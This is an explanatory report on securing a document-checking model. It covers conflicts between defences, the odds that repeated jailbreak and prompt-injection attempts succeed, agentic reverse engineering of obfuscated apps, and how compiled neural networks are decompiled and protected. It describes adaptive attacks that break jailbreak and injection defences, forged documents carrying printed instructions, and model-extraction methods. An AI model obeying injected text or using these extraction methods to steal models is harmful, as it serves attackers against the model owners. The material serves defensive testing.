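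The researchers compared 15 pairs with earlier studies. In eight pairs, the two members conflicted with each other, meaning at least one measure got worse. The results for 13 of the 15 pairs agreed with at least one earlier study. The table lists some of these pairs and some new ones. In the table, pruning means removing the parts of a network that a backdoor seems to use, and fingerprinting means recognising a stolen copy from its behaviour.

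| Defence | Combined with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Watermark planted in the training data | Conflict |
| Adversarial training | Pruning after training | Conflict |
| Adversarial training | Removal of unusual pictures before training | Both improve severely, in the framework's terms (over 5%) |
| Adversarial training | Fingerprinting | Conflict |
| Adversarial training | Differential privacy | Conflict |
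| Adversarial training | A network that cleans incoming pictures | Robust accuracy rises by over 5% |
| Cleaning incoming pictures | Fingerprinting | No change |
| Watermark planted in the training data | Pruning after training | Conflict |
| Watermark planted in the training data | Removal of unusual pictures before training | No change |

The watermark, which lets the owner prove that a copy of the model is stolen, was a 5-by-5-pixel pattern on a tenth of the training pictures. It is in effect a backdoor that the owner planted, so a defence that removes backdoors is likely to remove it too.

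The order in which defences are applied also matters. The watermark survived later adversarial training or pruning much better if the researchers removed unusual pictures before planting it. Filtering afterwards may well have thrown out some of the watermarked pictures. Defences that act before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations, which favours defences that act after training.

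Some of the smaller effects may be noise. Sharma and colleagues count a 2% change as interference, but they accept differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs when they reproduce published results. They also found that adding fingerprinting or an explanation tool to five other defences raised robust accuracy by more than 5%. This is odd because both tools normally examine a finished model without changing it.

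The privacy results also come from a weak privacy setting. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about e^ε, where e ≈ 2.718 and ε is the privacy budget. Landseer used ε = 50, which allows a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ and therefore guarantees almost no privacy. A stricter setting would need more noise and could produce different conflicts.

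The paper describes no attacks adapted to the combinations, so the gain from stacking two defences against adversarial examples could shrink under such an attack. Its results give the company good reason to repeat all four tests on the finished combination, but they are a poor basis for predicting how the company's own model will fare.

### Repeated attempts against models that take text

Attackers can try many different wordings on a language model, and a test that allows one trial per attack understates the risk. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

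1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% over ten attempts, 63% over 100 and 95% over 300. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 5%, the chance of success per attempt must be no more than about 0.05%. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take nearly 6,000 trials without a success.

Real attempts aren't independent. If one wording in 100 always works and the others never do, an attacker who repeats a single wording gains nothing after the first try, but one who tries 100 different wordings will probably find one that works. Attackers also learn from refusals, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula assumes.

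Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that rely on careful prompting, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to more than 95% with adapted ones. The researchers gave the attackers ample computing power, so the results show that the defences can be broken but not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need.

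*AutoDojo* (2026) found that the most robust defences against prompt injection were in the system around the model, rather than in its prompts, training or filters. The document checker takes only photographs. If the company added a language model to read the text on them, a forger could print instructions on a document, and the company would also need to test for prompt injection.

### A test plan for the document checker

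The company can run the following plan on every release candidate. The sample sizes and pass marks are invented, but the reasoning applies to other models.

| Test | Sample | Attack budget | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 10,000 genuine photographs | None | At most 120 flagged (100 is normal) |
| Adversarial, with the parameters | 1,000 altered documents | Four levels per colour value; 500 steps from each of ten random starts; adapted to any defence | At least 600 still caught |
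| Adversarial, through the API | 3,000 altered documents that the model catches without an attack | Four levels; 20 queries per document; verdicts without scores | None passes |
| Backdoor search | 500 altered documents | One patch covering up to 2% of the picture | Search finds the trigger in the poisoned copy, and nothing comparable in the candidate |
| Leakage | 10,000 training and 10,000 unseen photographs | Exact scores | At most 20 training photographs flagged when the attack flags ten unseen ones |
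| Extraction | 2,000 new photographs, half of them altered | 50,000 queries | Copy agrees at most five percentage points more often than one that learned without queries |

The test on ordinary photographs is needed because adversarial training can reduce accuracy. If the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 2%, the checker would flag another 499 honest customers a day.

An attacker who has the parameters will almost certainly beat a ResNet18 that has had only ordinary training, so a pass mark of zero failures would block every release. If the model catches 600 of 1,000 attacked documents, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 57% to 63%. With 60 of 100 caught, the interval would be about 50% to 69%. A model that passes with a 60% detection rate would still let through four in ten such forgeries. The company therefore shouldn't open an account based on the model's result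 alone, and should add a check that doesn't depend on the same picture, such as reading the chip in a passport.

The API test can reasonably require zero failures, because the attacker sees only 20 verdicts per document. If none of 3,000 forgeries passes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the pass rate, so a fraudster with 100 different forgeries would have at most a 9.5% chance of getting one through. With only 300 trials, that chance could be as high as 63%. If one forgery in 3,000 passes, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%. The testers would then need about 4,700 documents in total, with only that one failure, to bring the bound back to 0.1%. They should decide on any such extension before they start testing.

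If all 3,000 documents come from 30 forgery templates, a cautious tester would count only 30 trials, which raises the bound to about 10%. The company therefore gains more from finding new templates than from adding copies of old ones. The testers also need to repeat the test when someone publishes a stronger attack, even if the model hasn't changed.

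## Obfuscating compiled software and what analysts still recover

Forgers can spend as long as they like reverse engineering the document checker's phone app, which means working out how it functions from its shipped form. The usual defence is obfuscation, in which a tool rewrites the program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand.

Obfuscation makes recovery harder for an analyst but not impossible. The owner's phone has to run the program, so a determined owner can watch every instruction the processor carries out. Obfuscation aims to make recovery take more effort than the result is worth.

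The exception, a cryptographic method called indistinguishability obfuscation, is theoretical. If two programs are the same size and always give the same answers, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of them an obfuscated copy came from. Cryptographers have shown how to build it from assumptions that most of their field accepts, but the known constructions are far too slow and large for a phone app. They also wouldn't stop an attacker from running the app and studying its answers.

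### What compilation removes and leaves

A compiler translates source code into machine code, the numeric instructions a processor runs. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) lists names, types and comments among what compilation loses. Compilation keeps the program's steps, its constants, the text it displays and usually the names of the system functions it calls.

Suppose the app's source code has a function named accept_document, which returns 1 if the model's score for a photograph is above 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A disassembler lists the machine instructions, which load the score, compare it with 0.8 and jump elsewhere if it isn't greater. A decompiler turns them into something close to source code, such as "if (a1 > 0.8) return 1; else return 0;". The analyst can read the whole rule and only has to work out that a1 is the score.

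A debugger lets the analyst pause a running program at a chosen point, called a breakpoint, and read or change values in memory before letting it continue. Watching a program run this way is dynamic analysis, while disassemblers and decompilers are used for static analysis. Security researchers often combine the two (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026, *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*).

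Analysts rarely read a program from start to finish. They might search for the message "Document rejected", find the code that displays it and work backwards to the decision. They can also recognize a standard encryption algorithm by its distinctive constants.

### The main methods of obfuscation

The simplest method is symbol stripping, which deletes the table of function names that a compiler can leave in the file. The decompiler then labels accept_document with its address, for example sub_401130, but the comparison with 0.8 is as easy to read as before. Stripping makes the file smaller and doesn't slow the program, so every release should have it. The company keeps its own copy of the table to interpret crash reports.

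An opaque predicate is a condition whose result the programmer knows but the reader has to work out. For example, n × (n + 1) is even for any whole number n, because one of two consecutive numbers is always even. The obfuscator can write "if n × (n + 1) is even, compare the score with 0.8; otherwise, compare it with 0.3". The second comparison never runs, but the decompiler shows both. Bogus control flow adds many such false paths. An analyst can remove them by proving that the condition always holds, often with a constraint solver.

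Control-flow flattening hides the order of a program's steps. If an app crops a photograph, scales it and then classifies it, the obfuscator puts these steps side by side inside a loop, where a state number determines which one runs next.

| State | Step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | Crop | 18 |
| 18 | Scale | 54 |
| 54 | Classify | End |

Anyone can follow the state numbers through three steps, but an analyst needs a tool or a debugger when there are 300 steps and the program calculates the numbers as it runs.

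Mixed Boolean-arithmetic, or MBA, disguises a simple calculation by combining ordinary arithmetic with operations on bits. An obfuscator can replace a subtraction with

x − y = (x XOR y) − 2 × (NOT x AND y).

An obfuscator can replace the subtraction x − y with the equivalent formula (x XOR y) − 2 × (NOT x AND y). XOR gives 1 wherever the bits of two numbers differ, AND gives 1 where both bits are 1, and NOT flips every bit. If x = 5 and y = 3, which are 101 and 011 in binary, then x XOR y is 110, or 6, and NOT x AND y is 010, or 2. The formula gives 6 − 2 × 2 = 2, the same as 5 − 3. XOR counts every differing bit as positive, but a bit that only y has should count as negative, so the formula subtracts it twice. The obfuscator can apply such rules again to each part of the result until one subtraction fills a page.

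Virtualization is the most extensive form of obfuscation. The obfuscator invents an instruction set for an imaginary processor, translates a function into it and ships an interpreter to run the new instructions. The comparison with 0.8 might become the bytes 3A 07 91, meaning "load the score", "load 0.8" and "compare". A disassembler shows only the interpreter, and the three bytes look like data. The analyst has to find the part of the interpreter that handles each virtual instruction, work out what it does and translate the function back. *OASIF* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that obfuscated code often grows to hundreds of thousands of instructions.

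Packing compresses or encrypts the code in a program file, and a short loader restores it in memory when the program starts. Static analysis of the file finds only the loader and what looks like random data, but an analyst can let the loader finish, pause the program and save the restored code from memory. Some packers restore one function at a time, which makes recovering the code slower.

Integrity checks make a program harder to change. A toy check could add up the bytes of the code. If three bytes have the values 10, 20 and 30, the sum is 60. If an analyst changes the last byte to 31, the sum becomes 61 and the app stops. Real checks use a hash. They can also detect some debuggers, because a common kind of breakpoint overwrites an instruction. Analysts respond by removing the check, so obfuscators usually insert several that also protect each other. These checks don't hinder an analyst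 who reads the code without running it.

### How AI agents compare with human analysts

Basque and colleagues asked 48 people to understand two programs, a server with its own encrypted protocol (RPC) and an encrypted file manager (Secrets). Each program has 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code. The participants used IDA Pro, a standard disassembler and decompiler, and had no debugger. Each participant had help from a language model on one of the programs. This help nearly doubled the novices' rate of understanding, measured in points per minute, but made no significant difference to the experts' rate. The sessions ran in 2024 and 2025, with models such as GPT-4o.

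In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) then ran nine newer models on the same two programs as agents that chose what to open in IDA Pro. Each model analysed each program five times, again using only static analysis. The score counts how many of seven facts the final report contains, such as the administrator's password written into RPC. The researchers compared the agents with the ten people who had understood the most per minute on each program. The table gives average scores for these groups and six of the models.

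| Analyst | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were non-inferior to the top group on both programs, meaning that at the 5% significance level the data rule out their being more than one point behind. They took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 minutes for the top group on RPC and 47 on Secrets. Kimi K3's parameters are public, so an attacker with enough hardware can run it without going through a provider that could refuse the request.

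Two small programs are a narrow basis for a general claim. Their source code was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it. But the commercial models ran without their extended reasoning modes and might have done better with them.

Some of the weaker models failed because they handled the tools badly. Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a single graphics card, improved its score on RPC from 3.2 to 6.8 when the researchers put the whole decompiled program into its prompt. It had no comparable success on Secrets. An agent's low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up, which an attacker can easily fix.

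The successful agents worked differently from people. On RPC, the typical agent made 82% of its moves between functions that don't call each other, compared with 7% for the top people. It had already seen only 8% of the functions it opened, compared with 86% for the top people. The agents in effect collected nearly the whole program and reasoned about it at once, which works only if the program fits into the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

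To see how often programs fit in a model's context window, Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 of them, divided equally between Windows and Linux and between system programs and applications. Even with a window of at least a million tokens (word fragments), 1.9% of the Linux system programs and 39.1% of the Windows applications were too large. Disassembled code takes up about twice as much space as decompiled code. An agent can still read a large program in parts, but it then has to choose what to read and remember what it has learned. Obfuscation that inflates code fills the window faster, but this sample can't be used to measure how much faster because the researchers excluded packed programs.

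Basque and colleagues didn't obfuscate RPC and Secrets either, deliberately leaving out control-flow flattening, other traditional obfuscation and self-modifying code. The agents' success therefore shows that compilation alone protects a small program poorly, but not how much obfuscation would have slowed them down.

### How well models handle obfuscated code

Radey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which flattening and bogus control flow each cut the success rate of decompilation by more than 70%. The experiment used LLM4Decompile, a family of models trained to decompile code.

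*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested nine language models on six obfuscation methods. The models received the decompiled code of an obfuscated function and had to write a clean version. Decompiled code usually can't run, so the researchers estimated how closely each result matched the original's meaning. Their score combines a similarity rating from another language model with a count of shared features, such as function calls and return values. The table includes ChatDEOB, a small model trained for this task, and D810, a plug-in that undoes obfuscation by fixed rules.

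| Version compared with the original | Flattening | Bogus control flow | Opaque predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated code, untouched | 68.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 68.1% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.2% | 69.4% | 63.1% |
| ChatDEOB | 74.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% |
| D810 | 75.2% | 70.2% | Not tested |

The first row gives the obfuscated code's own scores, the baseline for the other rows. DeepSeek-R1's score of 72% on a flattened function is only four points above the obfuscated code's 68%, so it doesn't show that the model recovered most of the function. In several cases, a model's output was further from the original than the obfuscated code it was given.

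The score may also be unreliable. GooMBA, a tool that simplifies MBA expressions and proves that the result is equivalent, lowered the score for MBA code from 73.7% to 64.3%. If the proofs are sound, the code's meaning did not change, so the drop comes from the measure. D810, a free plug-in, raised the textual similarity of flattened code from 27% to 83%, but the code's meaning score rose by only seven points. The jump in textual similarity suggests that D810 can undo much of the standard flattening.

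Combining obfuscation methods helps the defender. With all six applied at once, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9% and ChatDEOB 58.3%. This test excluded D810 and GooMBA because they couldn't process the combinations. Both tools also did badly on malware that contained variations they had no rules for.

Virtualization is harder to undo, and newer models have been tested on commercial virtualization products. Wang and colleagues counted how many instructions in each product's custom instruction set a model could explain.

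| Model | Code Virtualizer | Themida | VMProtect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.5% | 32.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 41.3% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.2% | 40.6% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0% | 29.7% | 77.2% |

These shares of an instruction set don't translate directly into shares of a program. If a function uses ten different virtual instructions and a model has an independent 77.2% chance of explaining each, the chance that it explains all ten is 0.772^10, or about 7.5%. At the best rate for Themida, it would be about 0.01%. Assuming independence is pessimistic for the attacker, since a few known instructions often reveal the meaning of the next. An analyst may also need only part of the function. Themida was still the strongest of the three in this test.

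The protection is also becoming less effective against cheap models. Wang and colleagues used their own training method to raise the score of an open model with 14 billion parameters on VMProtect from 32.9% to 49.8%. They report single runs, so small differences between models are unreliable.

*Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for attackers. The researchers obfuscated short programming exercises, asked models to translate them into Python and tested the translations. GPT-4.1's pass rate was 92.9% with the original code and 90.0% with the obfuscated code. When the model had to clean up the obfuscated code before translating it, the rate fell to 86.8% because the extra step introduced new errors.

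These results differ because the studies used different inputs, measures and models. GPT-4.1 received source code with its loops and structure largely intact, and the exercises may well have been in its training data. LLM4Decompile started from machine code that the obfuscator had rearranged. A correct translation can still be unreadable, so a model could pass Wen and colleagues' tests and score badly on similarity. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are also considerably older than the agents that matched the top analysts on RPC and Secrets.

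The tools a model can use may matter most. Recon's *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), a talk at a reverse engineering conference, argues that models can now coordinate the tools that simplify obfuscated code, though they still do not understand such code perfectly. An agent could run D810 first and read the result, then use a debugger on any code D810 does not simplify. The company should plan for an attacker who has a current agent with all of these tools. None of the experiments above tested such an agent on an obfuscated program, so their figures probably understate what this attacker can do.

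Agents doing dynamic analysis need time for reasoning between steps, and Radey and colleagues expect protected programs to exploit this delay with strict time limits. They also warn that many agents can run any command, so a hostile program might trick one into attacking the analyst's machine.

### Copying a function without reading it

Obfuscating a function's code does not hide its behaviour, so an attacker who can query the function can train a copy on its answers without reading the code, as in model extraction.

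Maier and colleagues (2021) trained models to reproduce the outputs of compiled medical-imaging software. The software's functions combined two CT scans, taken at different X-ray energies, into new images, such as a map of iodine in the body. A single slice of a scan was enough training data. The copies reached a structural similarity above 0.98 in every case. This measure compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and identical images score 1. Such a copy may be good enough to compete with the original product, though small areas that matter to a doctor can contain errors even when the average score is high. The experiment didn't recover the manufacturer's code or show how the copies handle unusual scans.

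The same approach works on accept_document, whose threshold lies between 0 and 1. An attacker who can call the function with any score tries 0.5 first, then the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Each call halves the range, so ten calls locate the threshold to within 0.001. Virtualizing the comparison makes the function harder to find but doesn't increase the number of calls needed.

Some behaviour is much harder to copy by studying a program's outputs. If a function accepts only one 128-bit key, nearly every attempt returns the same refusal, so an attacker can't use the refusals to choose what to try next. Rare special cases can stay hidden for the same reason. Functions whose output changes smoothly with their input, as in medical imaging, are the easiest to copy. Obfuscation is therefore best suited to details that an attacker can't easily work out from the outputs, such as how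 the app detects a modified phone.

### Choosing functions and measuring the result

A company should remove secrets from its app before obfuscating it. A server password doesn't belong in the app, however well it is hidden, and any decision that can be made on the server or in protected hardware should be made there. For each remaining function, engineers should ask what an attacker would learn from reading the code and whether the function's outputs already reveal it.

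Next, they measure how much of the running time each function takes. If the app needs T milliseconds per photograph, a function takes up a share s of that time and obfuscation makes the function k times slower, the added time is

T × s × (k − 1).

In this example, T is 400 milliseconds, virtualization makes a function 50 times slower, and flattening with MBA makes it three times slower. These figures and those in the table are invented. Real slowdowns vary widely, so the engineers have to measure them.

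| Function | Share of time | Protection | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a modified phone | 0.1% | Virtualization and integrity checks | 20 ms |
| Selects which parts of a document to examine | 2% | Flattening, opaque predicates and MBA | 16 ms |
| Crops and scales photographs | 10% | Symbol stripping | None |
| Runs the neural network | 85% | Separate methods for model arithmetic | Measured separately |
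| Displays screens and menus | 2.9% | Symbol stripping | None |

The app becomes about 9% slower. Virtualizing the cropping and scaling as well would add almost two seconds per photograph, and a forger would learn little from that code anyway.

The protected build then has to pass all the tests again, including the comparison of phone and server on 20,000 photographs. The engineers should also try it on old phones and check whether antivirus programs flag it, since malware authors use packers too.

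Measuring the gain takes an experiment:

1. Write down five to ten facts that a forger would want, such as which signs of a modified phone the app looks for.
2. Give the plain build to some analysts and the protected build to others of similar skill. Anyone who has studied one build already knows the answers for the other.
3. Allow debuggers and deobfuscation tools, and include AI agents that can use them. Run the agents on an isolated machine.
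4. Record how many facts each analyst recovers, how long it takes and what it costs, including the fees for the models.
5. Repeat the agent runs, because one failure is weak evidence.

After five failures in five runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's true success rate is still 45%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Lowering the bound to about 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and even that result applies only to the agent, tools and time limit tested.

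Suppose the analysts need two hours for the plain build and 30 for the protected one. At €80 an hour, obfuscation raises the cost of an attack from €160 to €2,400. That will deter someone who wants to pass a single forged document. A gang that makes €500 from each accepted forgery recovers the cost with the fifth, provided its documents also get past the server. Changing the obfuscation with each release forces the gang to repeat some of the work, though usually less than the first time.

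The company should rerun the agents when a much stronger model or a new deobfuscation tool appears. If the protected build then doesn't take noticeably longer to analyse than the plain one, the engineers should replace or remove the obfuscation, because it still makes customers wait an extra 36 milliseconds per photograph.

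## Protecting neural networks compiled into apps and devices

A neural network needs different protection from the rest of the phone app because most of it is data. In *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues compiled a ResNet about as large as the document checker's model. The machine code took up 173 kilobytes and the parameters 44.7 megabytes. Obfuscation can make the code harder to read, but the app still has to contain the parameters and use them to process every photograph.

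### Three ways to ship a network

The simplest way to ship a model in an app is to put an ordinary model file in the app package. Anyone can download the app, unpack it with a free tool such as Apktool and take the file out. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can then use the published definition of TensorFlow Lite, a widely used format for phones, to turn the file into text that lists every layer with its settings and parameters. TensorFlow Lite can't calculate the gradients that PGD needs, but the attacker can rebuild the same layers in a framework that can.

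Encrypting the file prevents this only until the app starts, because the app has to decrypt the model before using it. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) built a tool that copies large blocks of memory just before an app releases them. By then the model is complete and unencrypted. The tool recognises it by layer names such as "conv1", or by finding a block the same size as the encrypted file. The researchers found unencrypted models in memory even in apps whose developers had encrypted the model several times or encrypted the code as well.

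The third way is to compile the network. A compiler such as TVM or Glow turns each operator, or a few neighbouring ones, into a machine-code function, so the app never loads a file that describes the layers.

| Shipped form | Readable in the package | Readable while the app runs | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model file | Layers, settings and parameters | The same | A tool that unpacks apps |
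| Encrypted file | Seemingly random data | The whole plain file | A tool that copies memory |
| Compiled model | Machine code, and parameters without labels | The order of the functions and the numbers they read and write | A decompiler for neural networks |

Sun and colleagues also counted how many apps protected their models. Of 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores, 1,468 ran machine learning on the phone, and 602 of those (41%) left their models unencrypted. On Google Play, only 26% of such apps used encryption. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 (65%) were unencrypted, though the paper incorrectly gives this share as 77%.

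The researchers report extracting models from 66% of the apps that used encryption. The 18 distinct models they extracted were used in 347 apps, or 43% of those with encrypted models. Most of the extracted models were commercial products, used for tasks such as recognizing identity cards and checking that a live person is in front of the camera. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because phones and apps have changed a great deal since 2020, but no newer count on this scale seems to exist.

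### How a decompiler rebuilds a network

A decompiler for neural networks has to work out what each function calculates, how the functions connect and which parameters each one uses. A compiled network goes through nearly the same steps for every picture, so one run on a meaningless picture is enough to observe the whole model. One run of an ordinary program reveals only some of its behaviour, because different inputs lead to different parts of the code.

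Zhong and colleagues give the example of a convolution with a 2-by-2 window and a 3-by-3 picture. The computer stores the nine picture values in a single line, from in[0] to in[8], and the window's four weights as w[0] to w[3]. The first result is

out[0] = in[0] × w[0] + in[1] × w[1] + in[3] × w[2] + in[4] × w[3].

To recover this formula, the attacker runs the function, records every instruction until the first result is finished, and discards the instructions that didn't contribute to it. Symbolic execution, which calculates with names instead of numbers, then turns the remaining instructions into the formula.

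Multiplying neighbouring values by weights and adding up the products is typical of a convolution. The values come in two pairs, so the window is two wide and two high. The second pair starts at in[3], which means each row of the picture has three values. The addresses from which the function reads the weights show where the parameters are. The attacker finds the connections by looking for functions that read what another function has written.

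Compilers can also leave the dimensions in the code. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows a function compiled by TVM that first compares the size of its input with 1, 28, 28, 28 and 4. The compiler had split 112 channels, each a grid of 28 by 28 values, into 28 groups of four to make the calculation faster, so multiplying 28 by 4 gives the original number of channels.

### What the decompilers recover

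*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presents BTD, which identifies operators with a trained classifier and then analyses a recorded run as described above. BTD processed 65 compiled models in 60 hours. It recovered the more than 100 million parameters of VGG, an image model, with an error rate below 0.1% from code compiled by TVM and with no errors from code compiled by Glow. Almost all the recovered models could be recompiled into programs that behaved like the originals.

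BTD needs a separate classifier for each compiler version, and Li and colleagues found that 57.9% of the TVM training data in this evaluation also appeared in the test data. When they retrained the classifiers without the overlap, accuracy was poor on other compiler versions, and the classifiers made too many errors even on the same version. BTD is therefore less automatic than its original results suggest, though a patient attacker can correct wrong operators by hand.

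The tool NeuroDeX gives the decompiled code to a language model, which needs no training on a particular compiler version. The tests covered 96 compiled models, including eight quantized to lower precision, a common practice on phones because it saves memory.

*NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to identify operators from what the program does as it runs, which makes it largely independent of the compiler. It recovered enough from a model compiled with a closed-source compiler to help with adversarial attacks. DnD, an older tool, analyses the loops in the code without running it.

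| Decompiler | Works on | Result without obfuscation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | TVM, in Zhong and colleagues' tests; several processor types | 82 of 82 functions in three image models | Needs to see the loops; copes poorly with compiler optimisation |
| BTD | TVM, Glow and NNFusion; x86 processors only | Nearly exact copies of large image models | Separate classifier for each compiler version |
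| NeuroScope | Several compilers, and programs that interpret a model; several processor types | Recovers models that earlier tools couldn't handle | Only 12 operators, according to Li and colleagues |
| NeuroDeX | TVM and Glow; several processor types | 99.2% of operators identified with TVM, 97.6% with Glow | Quantized models recovered only approximately |

After corrections, all 88 ordinary models that NeuroDeX recovered reached 100% inference accuracy, presumably meaning they gave the same answers as the originals. The quantized models averaged 72% when only the first choice counted and 86% when any of the top five did. Recovering their parameters also required a small amount of training data. Quantization may therefore slow a thief down a little, but a copy with 72% accuracy could still be useful for practising forgeries.

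BTD can't read a typical phone app, because most phones use ARM processors and BTD handles only x86, the type found in most PCs. The main results for the defences below come from tests against BTD, so they don't cover typical phone apps.

### Defences that change names, operators or data

General obfuscation does little to stop these tools. Zhong and colleagues applied four general obfuscators to six models and attacked the results with an extended version of BTD, which recovered 98.5% of the functions. Flattening and virtualization defeated DnD by hiding the loops, but they hardly affected BTD because it records what the program does as it runs. Tigress, one of the obfuscators that use virtualization, made the models 194 to 633 times slower.

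Zhou and colleagues' tool ModelObfuscator changes the names and structure in a TensorFlow Lite file. It replaces a layer name such as "Conv2D" with a random one such as "Tozwyu", falsifies the stated shapes, and adds layers and connections that do not affect the output. It also moves the parameters from the file into a modified copy of the TensorFlow Lite library, which can run the disguised model.

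Ten obfuscated models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. They took about 1% longer and used about 20% more memory, and the library and model together grew by 3 to 60 megabytes. The method stops tools that read the model file, but the parameters are still in the app. Zhou and colleagues recommend obfuscating the library too. Someone who watches the library as it runs could still find the parameters.

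NeuroShield, from Zhong and colleagues, changes a compiled model's operators and code. It merges several operators into one function, reorders the loops so that no single result is finished early, and inserts fake operators. For example, if a value inside the network always lay between 1.5 and 2.5 during training, NeuroShield can add a check that runs the real operator when the value is in that range, a fake addition when it is lower and a fake convolution when it is higher. Genuine photographs should take the real path, while BTD's random test data will often take a fake one.

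BTD recovered 1 of 33 functions (3.0%) from the protected image models and 201 of 426 (47.2%) from the language models, whose many connections make operators harder to merge. The protected ResNet took 23% longer to run. The fake operators also affected the 0.09% of its genuine test pictures that had a value outside the expected range, and accuracy fell from 86.16% to 86.10%. At that rate, they would affect 45 of the document checker's 50,000 photographs a day. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening the ranges by about 50%, which would have covered every test picture in their experiment.

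They argue that attackers rarely know what valid input looks like, because the data is often prepared elsewhere before it reaches the compiled model. This doesn't apply to the document checker. A forger can photograph a passport, let the app prepare the picture and record the values that enter each function. If the forger used those values instead of random ones, the fake operators would do much less to hide the real ones. The merging would still help, since on its own it limited BTD to 4 of the 33 functions.

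DynaMO also changes the data. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* that DynaMO disguises linear operations at the start of inference, calculates with the disguised numbers and restores the results at the end. A toy version could multiply the input by a secret number, say 7. If the real operation is doubling, an input of 1 becomes 7 and then 14. Anyone watching the calculation sees only those two numbers, and dividing by 7 at the end gives the right answer, 2.

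The trick fails for many nonlinear operations. The sigmoid function, for example, turns 1 into 0.73. If the app applies it to 7 and divides the output by 7, the result is 0.14. DynaMO can therefore protect only the linear operations, but networks also depend on nonlinear ones.

### How FLOB disguises floating-point arithmetic

FLOB, which Hu and colleagues presented in July 2026, applies mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA) to the network's own calculations. The usual MBA rules work only on whole numbers, but neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which computers store as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and the digits. Flipping one exponent bit can double a number or change it far more, so applying an MBA rule directly to the stored bits gives nonsense.

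FLOB avoids this by converting the numbers first. It would disguise the addition 3.75 + 1.5 as follows.

1. **Reduce the operations.** FLOB replaces multiplication and division of two variables with simpler steps. It can calculate 6 × 5, for example, as 6 + 24, because 5 is 1 + 4 and multiplying by 4 only shifts the bits. The addition in this example needs no such change.

2. **Convert to whole numbers.** Multiplying both numbers by 4 gives 15 and 6, or 1111 and 0110 in binary.

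3. **Work on the bits.** 15 XOR 6 is 1001, or 9, which scales back to 2.25. In this sense 3.75 XOR 1.5 is 2.25, although XOR isn't defined for ordinary floating-point numbers.

4. **Replace the addition.** One suitable rule is x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y). Since 15 AND 6 is 6, the result is 9 + 2 × 6 = 21.

5. **Convert back.** Dividing 21 by 4 gives 5.25, the correct sum.

FLOB generates random terms and looks for coefficients that make their sum equal to the original operation, instead of relying on a fixed list of rules. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the two terms are `((r AND x) XOR y) OR x` and `NOT (x XOR y) AND y`, where `r` is an extra number that has no effect on the result.

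FLOB finds the coefficients by trying only single bits, because a linear rule that holds for single bits also holds for longer whole numbers. If x is 0 and y is 1, the terms are 1 and 0 and the sum should be 1, so the first coefficient must be 1. If both bits are 1, both terms are 1 and the sum should be 2, so the second coefficient is also 1. For the inputs 15 and 6, the terms are also 15 and 6, which again add up to 21. If no coefficients fit, FLOB generates new terms.

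The conversion has to be exact for both very large and very small numbers, so Hu and colleagues use 2,240 bits for each number instead of the original format's 64. The disguised models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals in all their tests, but calculating with such long numbers is slow.

### What FLOB costs and how strong the evidence is

BTD reconstructed 100% of the functions in unprotected models and 4.51% of those in models protected by FLOB. Hu and colleagues report that the reconstruction rate was 32.82 percentage points lower with FLOB than with NeuroShield, which implies a rate of 37.33% with NeuroShield.

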